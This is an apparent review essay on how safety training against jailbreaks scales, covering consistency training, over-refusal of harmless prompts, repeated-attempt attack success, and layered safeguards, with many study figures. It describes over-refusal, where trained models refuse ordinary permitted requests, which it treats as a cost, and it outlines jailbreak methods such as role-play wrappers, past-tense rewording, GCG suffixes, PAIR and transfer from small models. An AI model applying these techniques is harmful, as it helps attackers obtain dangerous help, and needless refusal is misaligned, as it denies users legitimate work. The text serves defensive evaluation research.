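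Consistency training is an attempt to choose a better training target. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) observe that a model often refuses a direct request but answers it when a jailbreak surrounds it. They train the model to respond to the wrapped request $x'$ as it responds to the plain request $x$. One version is ordinary refusal training, except that the prompt contains a jailbreak and the target is the model's own answer to the plain request.

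The other version matches activations instead of words. It makes this distance small, averaged over the model's layers and over the tokens at the end of the prompt that $x$ and $x'$ have in common:

$$\big\| h_\theta(x') - h_{\theta_0}(x) \big\|^2$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations and $\theta_0$ for the model's parameters before training. If the model processed the two prompts identically from that point on, the wrapper would have little influence left.

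Irpan and colleagues made their training set by wrapping harmful requests in role play, adding text before or after them, and hiding them in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the altered one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs depending on the model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode turned off, training the model to respond to altered requests as it did to plain ones reduced attack success on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests with jailbreaks added, from 67.8% to 2.9%.

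This result is promising but doesn't measure transfer, because Irpan and colleagues tested familiar and unseen jailbreaks together and report only the combined success rate. If half of the attempts used unseen jailbreaks, at most 5.8% of those could have succeeded. If only a tenth did, the limit would be 29%. Success averaged 5.7% across ClearHarm and a second set of jailbreak attempts collected by other researchers, which implies about 8.5% on the second set. That is still low, but the model also answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful.

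Training a model to match activations left average attack success at 38.1%, compared with 5.7% for training it to match answers. Irpan and colleagues note that the activation method works less well on jailbreaks that add text at the end, because the prompts with and without that text then have little of their endings in common. The source of the refusals mattered much less. Training on refusals written by an older model worked about as well against jailbreaks as training on the model's own refusals, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

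Lu and colleagues' results are the best evidence that the training target can affect robustness even when the prompts stay the same. Jailbreaks succeeded a third as often after training that penalised harmful answers to 1,000 plain harmful requests as after training that taught safe answers to them. Yong and Bach's 50 examples of safety reasoning also covered only plain requests, but training on them sharply reduced the success of attacks that reword requests in the past tense. A developer who has run out of new attack families to collect may therefore still improve robustness by changing what the model learns from the existing ones.

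The number of families can still matter. AttentionSwitch's test attacks included no ciphers or other encodings, and most left the harmful request readable somewhere in the prompt. A model that already refuses the plain request can resist such attacks by ignoring the surrounding text. FlipAttack disguises the request itself, so the model has to recover the meaning before it can recognise the harm. Broad transfer may depend on whether the model still recognises the request as harmful, which would help explain why results differ so much between test suites.

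### Missing examples and accidents of training

The past-tense result is the clearest example of a failure that more data can fix. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute it to a lack of past-tense requests in the refusal data available in 2024, and a few hundred examples corrected it in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They note that the gap was surprising because refusal training generally carries over to other languages and to some encodings. They suspect that models represent the same idea similarly in English and French but have to represent past and present differently. A translated request may therefore be closer to the training data than one rewritten in the past tense, even though the translation looks more different.

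The fix shows that developers can fill a known gap, but not that filling it protects against other gaps, because the test used new requests with the same kind of rewording. A developer following this approach would need to find each gap first, and the surprising difference between tense and language suggests that people are poor at predicting where gaps will be.

Missing examples only partly determine a model's weaknesses, because models trained on the same data don't always fail on the same prompts. Chang and colleagues measured a correlation in failure rates of 0.81 between separate pretraining runs on the same data and 0.98 between copies of one run. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one model's failure rates that the other predicts, which is about two thirds for separate runs and 96% for copies.

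Chang and colleagues then repeated a pretraining run with the same data, data order and starting weights. Two repeats on the same hardware should have been identical except for tiny differences in how the processors carried out and rounded calculations, yet their correlation was only 0.85. Much of the difference between models' weaknesses therefore comes from chance variation during training, which the choice of dataset doesn't control.

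These accidents affect which attack works best. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 jailbreak templates by success rate on each model. The top template stayed on top in 67% of comparisons between copies of the same run, but in only 27% of comparisons between runs on the same data. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, the order reversed in about a quarter of comparisons between runs and about 2% of comparisons between copies.

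The strongest prompts still worked across training runs. On the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model, a model from another run on the same data failed only about 7% less often. The differences were concentrated in particular combinations of template and request. When Chang and colleagues removed the effects of each template's overall strength and each request's overall difficulty, the difference in correlation between copies and separate runs grew from 0.21 to 0.53. A developer can expect old attack collections to expose the most serious weaknesses a new model shares with others, but not all of the weaknesses specific to it.

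Both explanations therefore have support, but for different kinds of failure. Missing examples can explain failures that many models share, such as those on requests rephrased in the past tense, while accidents of training can explain why a particular combination breaks one model and not another. Adversarial training on a broad set of attacks probably removes the shared failures first. If so, the remaining failures would increasingly be specific to the model, and more data from other sources would help less and less.

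Chang and colleagues did not test that prediction. When they replaced the safety data for three models with examples from other public datasets, the gap between copies and separate runs barely changed (0.178 compared with 0.175). But all their models were small (at most 1 billion parameters), and jailbreaks still got past their refusals about 28% of the time, after correction for the judge's errors. A heavily trained model that fails on far fewer prompts could have a different mix of shared and individual weaknesses. For now, the safest course after a new pretraining run is to search for attacks again, even if the data and safety training have not changed.

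## The cost in refused harmless requests

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Refusal training can move a model partway toward this, so a lower attack success rate may mean that the model recognises attacks better or only that it refuses more requests of every kind. For instance, Anthropic's prototype classifiers resisted attacks well in the company's bug bounty but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

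Over-refusal can also distort a scaling curve. If each larger dataset makes the model more cautious, attack success falls partly because of that caution, and the curve overstates how much the model learned from the added examples. Hu and colleagues' scaling curve should have little of this distortion, because their models had similar compliance scores.

### Comparing defences at the same over-refusal

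The comparison is easiest for guard classifiers because they give each input a score. Researchers can set every classifier's threshold to block the same share of harmless inputs and then compare attack success. Peng and colleagues, whose patches left the refusal rate unchanged, also plotted attack success over a range of refusal rates. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) compares jailbreak detectors at false alarm rates of 5% and 1%.

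Because a fine-tuned model has no threshold to adjust, the developer has to train several versions and measure over-refusal and attack success for each. The developer discards any version that another matches or beats on both rates. The remaining versions form a trade-off curve. To choose among them, the developer sets a target for one rate and picks the version that meets it with the lowest value of the other.

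Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five models in 130 runs. They tested on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts in Arabic, and looked for the version of each model that refused the fewest harmless prompts while still refusing at least 90% of the harmful ones. When they trained on refusals alone, the refusal rate on harmful prompts levelled off within a few steps, but the rate on harmless prompts kept climbing, which a developer who tracked only the harmful prompts would have missed. Three models were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts by the tenth step, and the other two by the thirtieth.

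Mixing in helpful answers gave much better results. The selected versions refused about 90% to 93% of harmful prompts and 14% to 23% of harmless ones. Two of the five models improved on both measures after training. In the other three, refusals of harmful prompts rose by 13 to 23 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 10 to 13.

Another useful check is to compare a defence with refusing at random. Suppose a model starts with attack success $A_0$ and over-refusal $B_0$, and then refuses an extra share of all prompts without regard to their content. Attack success and the share of harmless prompts it answers shrink by the same factor, so when over-refusal reaches $B$, attack success is

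$$A_{\text{random}} = A_0\,\frac{1-B}{1-B_0}$$

A defence has learned to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones only if its attack success is below this value.

The measured refusal rate also depends on which harmless prompts the test uses. Before any extra training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 4.5% of plain harmless prompts but 20% to 22% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, such as long role-play scenarios with an innocent request inside. A test of only plain questions would miss most of the over-refusal that adversarial training causes.

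### Training on the hardest prompts

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) report those figures for Llama in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They asked whether a model learns more from the attacks that succeed against it most often. They took 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, sampled 64 answers to each from the model they wanted to protect, and had three judge models vote on whether each answer was harmful. They defined a prompt's hardness as the share of its 64 answers that the majority judged harmful.

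Gupta and colleagues dropped the prompts that never broke the 8B model, more than half of the total, because they gave it no failures to learn from. They also dropped five prompts that broke it every time, because there was no safe answer to use as a training target. They paired each of the remaining 2,388 prompts with one of the model's own safe answers, then trained one copy of the model on the hardest half and another on a random half. Most of the easier half would have added little, since about three quarters of those prompts had broken the model in at most 3 of 64 attempts.

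In two further versions, they alternated the same attacks with an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, each paired with a helpful answer. The table shows the 8B model's results on WildJailbreak's test prompts, except for the plain harmless prompts, which come from another collection. The last column applies the random-refusal formula to the over-refusal in the third column.

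| Training data | Attack success | Refusal of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusal of plain harmless prompts | Attack success with random refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 2.4% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 3.2% |
| Hardest half and harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Random half and harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 10.4% |

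The model trained on attacks alone learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak but very little about whether the request inside was harmful. Its results are almost the same as if it had refused jailbreak-like prompts at random, although the second column makes the training look successful. On a second set of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, refusals rose from 20% to between 74% and 80%. A copy trained on plain harmless prompts showed a much smaller increase, so the attacks caused most of the over-refusal.

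Adding the harmless prompts cut refusals on the two jailbreak-like sets to between 30% and 51%, but raised attack success by 3 to 5 percentage points. Both mixed versions did clearly better than random refusal. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with worse over-refusal, at 90% to 94% after training on attacks alone and 52% to 72% after mixing.

The mixed versions did less well on a second set of attacks, from WildGuardMix. Training the 8B model on the random half and harmless prompts raised its attack success rate from 3.2% to 4.4%. The trained model also refused about twice as many of the WildGuardMix harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. Since both measures got worse, the developer would have done better not to train this model. Some of the harm came from fine-tuning in general, because training on plain harmless prompts also raised attack success.

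In the mixed versions of the 8B model, choosing the hardest prompts instead of random ones cut attack success from 7.9% to 5.1% but raised over-refusal from 30% to 49%. If the version trained on random prompts refused enough extra prompts at random to reach 49%, its attack success would be about 5.8%. So roughly three quarters of the apparent advantage comes from refusing more often. On the 3B model, the share is a little over half. Hard prompts probably do teach the model something extra, but much less than Gupta and colleagues' headline reduction of 35% to 50% in attack success suggests.

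### Refusal phrases and reasons

Refusals spread to harmless prompts because a training step on one prompt also changes the model's answers to similar ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked this during fine-tuning and found that training continues to affect prompts that only sound harmful in much the same way as harmful ones. Training the model to refuse harmful prompts therefore makes it more likely to refuse prompts that only sound harmful.

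Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced much of this spread to the wording of the training answers. A typical refusal contains a stock phrase, such as an apology for being unable to help, followed by a reason. They trained four base models on ordinary instructions plus refusals that contained only the phrase, only the reason, or both. They then tested the models on harmless questions containing alarming words. Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to blow up a balloon after training on refusals with both parts, but gave instructions after training on reasons alone.

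The table shows the share of such harmless questions that Llama-3.1-8B failed to answer properly, including partial refusals.

| Safety examples | Phrase only | Phrase and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 54% | 60% | 35% |
| 512 | 68% | 63% | 29% |
| 1,024 | 75% | 64% | 33% |
| 2,048 | 82% | 66% | 34% |

Training on reasons alone gave the fewest false refusals at every training set size, on all four models. With phrases alone, an eightfold increase in data raised false refusals from 54% to 82%. Compliance with plainly harmful requests was already 3% or less with the smallest set, so the extra examples made the model much less useful and could barely improve its measured safety.

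On three of the models, false refusals still increased with more safety data when the models were trained on reasons alone. The rates rose from between 24% and 32% with 256 safety examples to between 34% and 44% with 2,048. The number of ordinary instructions apparently stayed at 1,024 throughout, so refusals made up a growing share of the training data, which may explain part of the rise.

Dropping the phrases made Llama only slightly less safe. On four collections of jailbreaks and other harmful requests, it complied with an average of 20% after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on both reasons and phrases. On one set of plain harmful requests, however, it complied with 6% after training on reasons alone and 2% after training on both.

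Two further tests help explain the effect. In one, Kim and Kim put the refusal phrase only on answers to harmful requests containing a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model linked the phrase to it and answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting (photographs, for example), down from 88%, with little change for three of the four other words they tested. In the other, they began every reason with "Thank you for asking!" and false refusals rose from 35% to 55%. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from repeating any fixed opening, even a friendly one, across the safety examples.

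### Safety gained and capability lost

Safety training can make a model less useful in ways other than refused requests. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) also measured the model's capabilities after training. They started from the form of consistency training that Irpan and colleagues found most effective against jailbreaks. That method uses the model's answers to plain requests as training targets, and collects them once, before training begins.

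In the on-policy version, the model writes its own answer $y$ to the jailbroken request $x'$ at each step of training. A frozen copy of the original model, with parameters $\theta_0$, reads the plain request $x$ and computes how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. Training reduces the average of

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

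The difference is large when the jailbreak leads the model to write something that the frozen copy would almost never write in response to the plain request. Because the training answers come from the current model, training corrects mistakes the model actually makes and is less likely to change its other behavior.

Both methods used 100 harmful requests with PAIR-style jailbreaks. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker against each finished model and gave it 40 attempts at each of 83 new requests. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, and scores on tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and instruction following.

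| Model | Consistency training | Attack success | Science | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | Fixed answers | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | On-policy | 0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | Fixed answers | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| | On-policy | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
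| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| | Fixed answers | 0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | On-policy | 0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The gpt-oss-20b rows show why attack success should be reported alongside a measure of capability. Both methods reduced attack success to zero, but after training on fixed answers the model could barely do mathematics. On-policy training kept nearly all of that ability and made every model at least as robust as training on fixed answers did. It still lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by about 20 points in both science and mathematics, a loss that the paper's title plays down.

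The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of on-policy training. Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for the fixed answers, and gentler training might have done less damage. On-policy training also took about 16 hours for the three models, compared with roughly 20 minutes for training on fixed answers. Han and colleagues say that training on fixed answers caused much more over-refusal on gpt-oss-20b, but they give no rate for it. Their results therefore show the trade-off between safety and capability more clearly than the one between safety and over-refusal.

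### Whether over-refusal sets the limit on safety data

One view is that developers reach the limit of false refusals they will accept well before they run out of attacks to train on. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) gave an early version of this argument, reporting that a few hundred safety examples made its models much safer, but too many made them refuse safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones. In *DataRx* (2026), a larger share of safety data generally lowered attack success but increased over-refusal, and in some cases both rose.

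The exchange rate also tends to worsen. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) reports three versions of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on different mixtures of attacks and harmless data:

| Attack success | Harmless requests refused | Remaining successes removed | Extra refusals, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2.0% | | |
| 0.55% | 2.7% | 68% | 0.7 |
| 0.39% | 4.3% | 29% | 1.6 |

The second step removed a much smaller fraction of the remaining successes than the first and added more than twice as many refusals. Zbib and colleagues found that raising the required refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 95% increased over-refusal by another 8 to 23 percentage points, and one of their five models had no version that reached 95%. Defences that work without retraining can follow the same pattern. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive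 Jailbreak Attack* (2026), a simple reminder to the model reduced attack success by 11.7 points for each added point of false refusals, while the full layered defence reduced it by only 2.9.

The opposing view is that most of these refusals come from poor harmless training data, which developers can fix. For example, in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) greatly increased the number of refusal examples for a small Portuguese model but kept the same 200 general examples, and the model refused 50% of harmless test prompts. That fell to 23.5% with 1,700 general examples, and to 11.8% with more examples of helpful answers to sensitive requests. The model still refused nearly all harmful requests. These tests had only 34 harmless and 16 harmful prompts, but in a larger test the final version refused 97% of harmful prompts and 9% of harmless ones.

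The kind of harmless data may matter more than the amount. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from harmful training requests while keeping the rest of the wording. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet, for example, became one about opening it legally. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 ordinary instructions as the harmless part of a Llama 3 model's training data.

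With the matched examples, refusals fell from 57% to 21% on a set of everyday requests and from nearly 100% to 59% on a set of difficult look-alikes. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the matched data, because the model trained with ordinary instructions refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which suggests that its training was badly tuned. But the matched data also did much better under a reinforcement learning method that didn't have this problem with mathematics.

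Training with the matched data still involved a trade-off between resisting attacks and avoiding over-refusal. Attack success on one set of harmful requests was 8.0% for the model trained with matched data and 1.4% for the model trained with ordinary instructions. Under reinforcement learning, the rates were 25% and 8%. When Xue and colleagues made the harmless examples less similar to the harmful ones, attack success fell again and over-refusal rose.

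The evidence favours the second view for developers who have given little attention to their harmless data. They can remove much of the over-refusal by adding harmless look-alikes along with attacks and by training on specific reasons instead of stock phrases. The first view describes what happens after these changes. Gupta and colleagues' mixed versions still refused at least 30% of jailbreak-like harmless prompts, and Zbib and colleagues measured the over-refusal that came with the stricter target in models that already had helpful answers in their training data. None of these experiments increases attacks and matched harmless examples together over a wide range, so developers can't use them to judge whether more of both is worth paying for.

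## Whether low attack success holds against persistent attackers

A developer could cut the attack success rate to 1%, keep over-refusal low, and still have a model that a persistent attacker can break. Many safety tests allow one attempt per request or replay a fixed list of attacks, so they can't measure how quickly an attacker's success rate rises with effort.

### From one attempt to a hundred

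If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt independently has a probability $p$ of 1% of succeeding, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Halving $p$ reduces that chance to 39%, but the attacker can raise it back to 63% by making 200 attempts.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a more than 99% chance against Neon.

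In practice, success usually rises more slowly than it would if attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections against that Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% with ten and 99% with 100. VentureBeat reports that when the newer Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, injections succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Independent attempts would have reached that level after eight.

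One reason is that some requests are much harder to attack than others. If an attack always works on 1% of requests and never works on the rest, its success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100. For a given average success rate per attempt, differences between requests can only lower the success rate over repeated attempts, so the simple formula gives an upper limit as long as the attempts at each request are independent.

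Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own chance of success, drawn from a flexible bell- or U-shaped family called the Beta distribution. For large $N$, the share of requests that survive $N$ attempts is then approximately

$$C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is small when many requests are very hard to break. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted attack success after 1,000 with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attempt can rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the weaker of two attacks on the first attempt was the stronger by the fifteenth.

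The power law is disputed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that attack success over repeated attempts does not follow a power law cleanly, and uses a different distribution to model the differences between prompts. Predictions far beyond the number of attempts tested are therefore unreliable.

All these formulas also assume that the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts. An attacker who studies each refusal can make later attempts more likely to succeed than the first, as OpenAI found when its automated attackers could read the defender's responses.

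Even repeating a harmful request without a jailbreak can elicit a harmful answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 100 times. None of the requests had succeeded in their baseline test, but half drew at least one harmful answer when repeated, according to a judge model. A cruder judge, which only looked for refusal phrases, counted all 50 as successes.

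Judging errors accumulate over repeated attempts, as real failures do. A judge that mislabels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time, would record at least one successful attack for 63% of requests after 100 attempts, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Some of the failures in Nguyen and colleagues' test may be judging errors.

Persistent attacks can also fail completely. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 failed. If those attempts were independent, the success rate was probably below 0.05%. Single attempts against the same model in the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, so a rate measured in one setting does not reliably predict the rate in another.

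### Risk plotted against compute

Counting attempts treats a quick question and a long automated search as equal effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead measures effort in arithmetic operations. It tests models on 200 harmful requests using GCG, PAIR and ready-made jailbreak templates, with up to ten steps per request.

For each number of steps, they plotted the share of requests broken so far against the average compute used per request, including the compute needed to run the target model. This risk-compute curve rises from left to right as the attack progresses. A defence can move the curve to the right, so that the same success takes more compute, or lower the share of requests eventually broken.

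Ehghaghi and colleagues drew these curves for four versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The second trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and the last uses reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Each cell in the table gives the compute, in trillions of operations, needed to break half of the requests, followed by the share broken after ten steps.

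| Last stage completed | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59; 100% | 11; 100% | 9; 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | not reached; 31% | not reached; 42% | 52; 50% |
| Preference training | 521; 52% | 80; 75% | 41; 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 504; 54% | 72; 79% | 26; 90% |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the model most of its protection, but later training stages removed much of it. After the final stage, the templates succeeded on 90% of requests, up from 50% after fine-tuning, and needed half as much compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data included too few attacks and that the final stage's rewards gave too little weight to well-judged refusals, but they did not test either explanation. Because later training can undo some of the benefit of safety data, developers should measure that benefit in the finished model.

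Model size affected GCG more than it affected the templates. GCG took 20 times as much compute to succeed on half of the requests with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as with the 0.5-billion one, while the templates took only 2.8 times as much. The templates still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten steps on the larger model, compared with 99% on the smaller one. GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73%.

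Much of the twentyfold increase comes from the compute needed to run a model about 15 times as large, because GCG tests 128 candidate strings on the target at every step. An attacker can avoid that compute by searching on a small model and trying the results on a large one. Strings found on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, although further searching raised that rate only slightly.

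### Higher cost and a lower ceiling

Safety training can also make attacks take more compute without much reducing their eventual success. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra reinforcement learning for safety. The templates needed about 16% more compute to break half of the requests on the safer version, but after ten steps they had broken 83%, close to the 86% they broke on the original. The training helped more against PAIR, whose success fell from 98% to 75%. But GCG's success rose from 36% to 67%, possibly because the training used natural-language attacks, which are nothing like GCG's strings.

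This changes what a return on training means. Imagine a model that fails on 10% of attempts at every request, and two defences that each halve that rate. One makes every request twice as hard to break, while the other makes half of the requests unbreakable and leaves the rest alone. With independent attempts, the results would be:

| Attempts | No defence | Every request twice as hard | Half of requests unbreakable |
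|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99% | 50% |

The two defences give the same result on a one-attempt test. After 100 attempts, the first has roughly doubled the attacker's work but barely reduced their success rate, while the second has halved it. A developer who sees one-attempt success fall with each doubling of safety data can't tell which of these improvements the data is producing. Howe and colleagues' slope relating attack compute to defence compute describes only the first, the increase in the attacker's work.

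Ehghaghi and colleagues ran their attacks for only ten steps, so success rates might have kept rising beyond the final values they measured. They also did not adapt their attacks to particular defences, so real attackers may need less compute than the curves suggest.

### Harmful answers behind a refusal

A refusal shows only one of the answers a model might have given. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measure the others through harmful reachability, the total probability of all the harmful ways in which the model could continue from a prompt $x$:

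$$H_L(x) = \sum_{y\ \text{harmful}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The sum is over the $L$-token continuations $y$ that a judge labels harmful. There are too many possible continuations to check, so Kapoor and colleagues keep only the most probable next tokens at each step. With at most two choices at each of eight steps, the judge checks at most 256 continuations.

They compared reachability with attack success on JailbreakBench requests. For the plain requests, they recorded the model's answer when it always picks the most probable token. They then applied 18 jailbreak templates and counted a request as broken if any template ever drew a harmful answer. The last column uses the template with the highest reachability for each request.

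| Model | Success, plain requests | Reachability, plain requests | Success, 18 templates | Reachability, 18 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.4% | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 100% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 21.1% | 100% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.2% | 77% | 14% |

All four models looked perfectly safe on the plain requests, although Mistral-7B's reachability was about 100 times that of Llama-3.1-8B. With the templates, three models looked equally unsafe, and Mistral-7B was less exposed than the two Qwen models. A developer who plotted attack success against the amount of safety data could see a flat line at 0% or 100% while the underlying probabilities were still changing.

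The plain-request comparison exaggerates how hidden the danger is. Chatbots usually choose among probable tokens at random, so a test that sampled a few answers to each request would probably catch much of Mistral-7B's weakness. Eight tokens is also only a few words, so the judge often must decide from an answer's opening whether the rest would be harmful.

Kapoor and colleagues checked reachability against 100 sampled answers for each of 540 combinations of request and template. Its rank correlation with the actual rate of harmful answers was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model. Reachability is therefore a useful guide to where a model is weak, but it can't replace attacking the model. It also requires access to the model's token probabilities and covers only the prompts someone thought to test.

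### When the attacker changes method

A safeguard can do very well against one persistent method of attack and poorly against another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards separately on Vicuna-7B, a weakly protected open model, using two attacks. One attack recombined sentences from a fixed pool and placed them before the request. In the other, a language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. The table shows the share of attempts that drew a harmful answer, over three runs on 100 requests.

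| Attack | Median candidates tested per request | No safeguard | Guard classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombined sentences | 720 | 74% | 3% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 24 | 22% | 19% |

The guard removed 96% of the first attack's successes but only about 13% of the second's. The second attack, which rewrites requests, did worse than the first against the bare model and every other safeguard, as expected from its much smaller budget. That budget can't explain why it did better against the guard, and with 720 candidates it might have succeeded even more often. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the guard recognised the first attack's added sentences as a jailbreak but read many of the rewritten requests as harmless.

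Other safeguards in the set were even more specialised. A probe on the model's activations caught 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the recombined-sentence attacks, which the researchers had optimised to evade the probe. A filter for improbable text caught every prompt that ended in a machine-optimised suffix but none of the recombined-sentence attacks.

Stacking the safeguards helped less than their separate results implied. Without the guard, the other six together let through 57% of attacks, but when the researchers attacked those six one at a time, only 47% of requests got through every one. All seven together cut the success rate of the recombined sentences to 2%, but they also refused 83% of harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed used small, older models, so these figures are more a warning about method than an estimate for current products.

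Commercial models can also withstand one group's jailbreaks and fail against another's. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four models against jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withstood every attempt. The same month, Kahn (2026), in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'*, reported that a British government agency had broken GPT-5.6's protections against misuse for cyberattacks.

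The two findings are compatible. FAR.AI ran roughly 1,500 attacks, mostly taken from public jailbreaks. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains that FAR.AI deliberately left out attackers who adjust after each refusal. FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum that any deployed model should pass. OpenAI may also have changed its safeguards between the two tests.

### The value of making attacks expensive

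Supporters of further training can reply that any system can be broken, and that security engineers have long rated systems by how much work it takes to break them. Ehghaghi and colleagues similarly argue that developers should aim to make attacks require more resources than realistic attackers would spend, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

Some models have become much harder to jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute broke every system it tested, but the time needed grew from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000, but it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

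Extra attempts also give the developer more chances to notice the attacker. Suppose that after each failed attempt, there is a chance $q$ that the developer detects the attacker and shuts them out for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then

$$\frac{p}{p+q-pq}$$

With $q$ at 5%, an attacker who succeeds on 1% of attempts eventually gets through 17% of the time. If training lowers that rate to 0.1%, the attacker gets through only 2% of the time. Without detection, the attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually at either rate, and training would only increase the number of attempts needed. With monitoring, training can also lower the attacker's overall chance of success, so training and monitoring are more valuable together than separately.

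This argument has limits, because a banned attacker can open another account, and someone who downloads an open model can attack it unobserved for as long as they like. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. One person can also spend $14,000 finding a universal jailbreak and then share it, so that others can use it for almost nothing until the developer patches it. Making jailbreaks more expensive to find works best when the developer can also shorten the time each one stays useful.

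### What a convincing test would report

A single attack success rate leaves out most of what a buyer or regulator would need to know. A better report would give the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, along with the compute, money and expert hours the attackers used. Anthropic's bug bounty, for instance, came with an estimate of the hours participants spent.

Comparisons between attacks also need to allow each attack the same number of attempts. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Vicuna-7B, a rewriting attack with up to 25 answers per request beat a fiction-based attack with one answer by 32 percentage points. When both had at most five answers, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points, though the researchers had also reduced the number of separate searches it could run.

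The attackers should know how the defence works and search for new attacks against the complete system, with every filter on. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite an evaluation in which attacks adapted this way broke 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the defences' developers had generally reported attack success rates near zero. At least one attack family should be absent from the defence's training, and the report should give results for each family separately. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, averaging the guard's 3% and 19% would have hidden the more important result.

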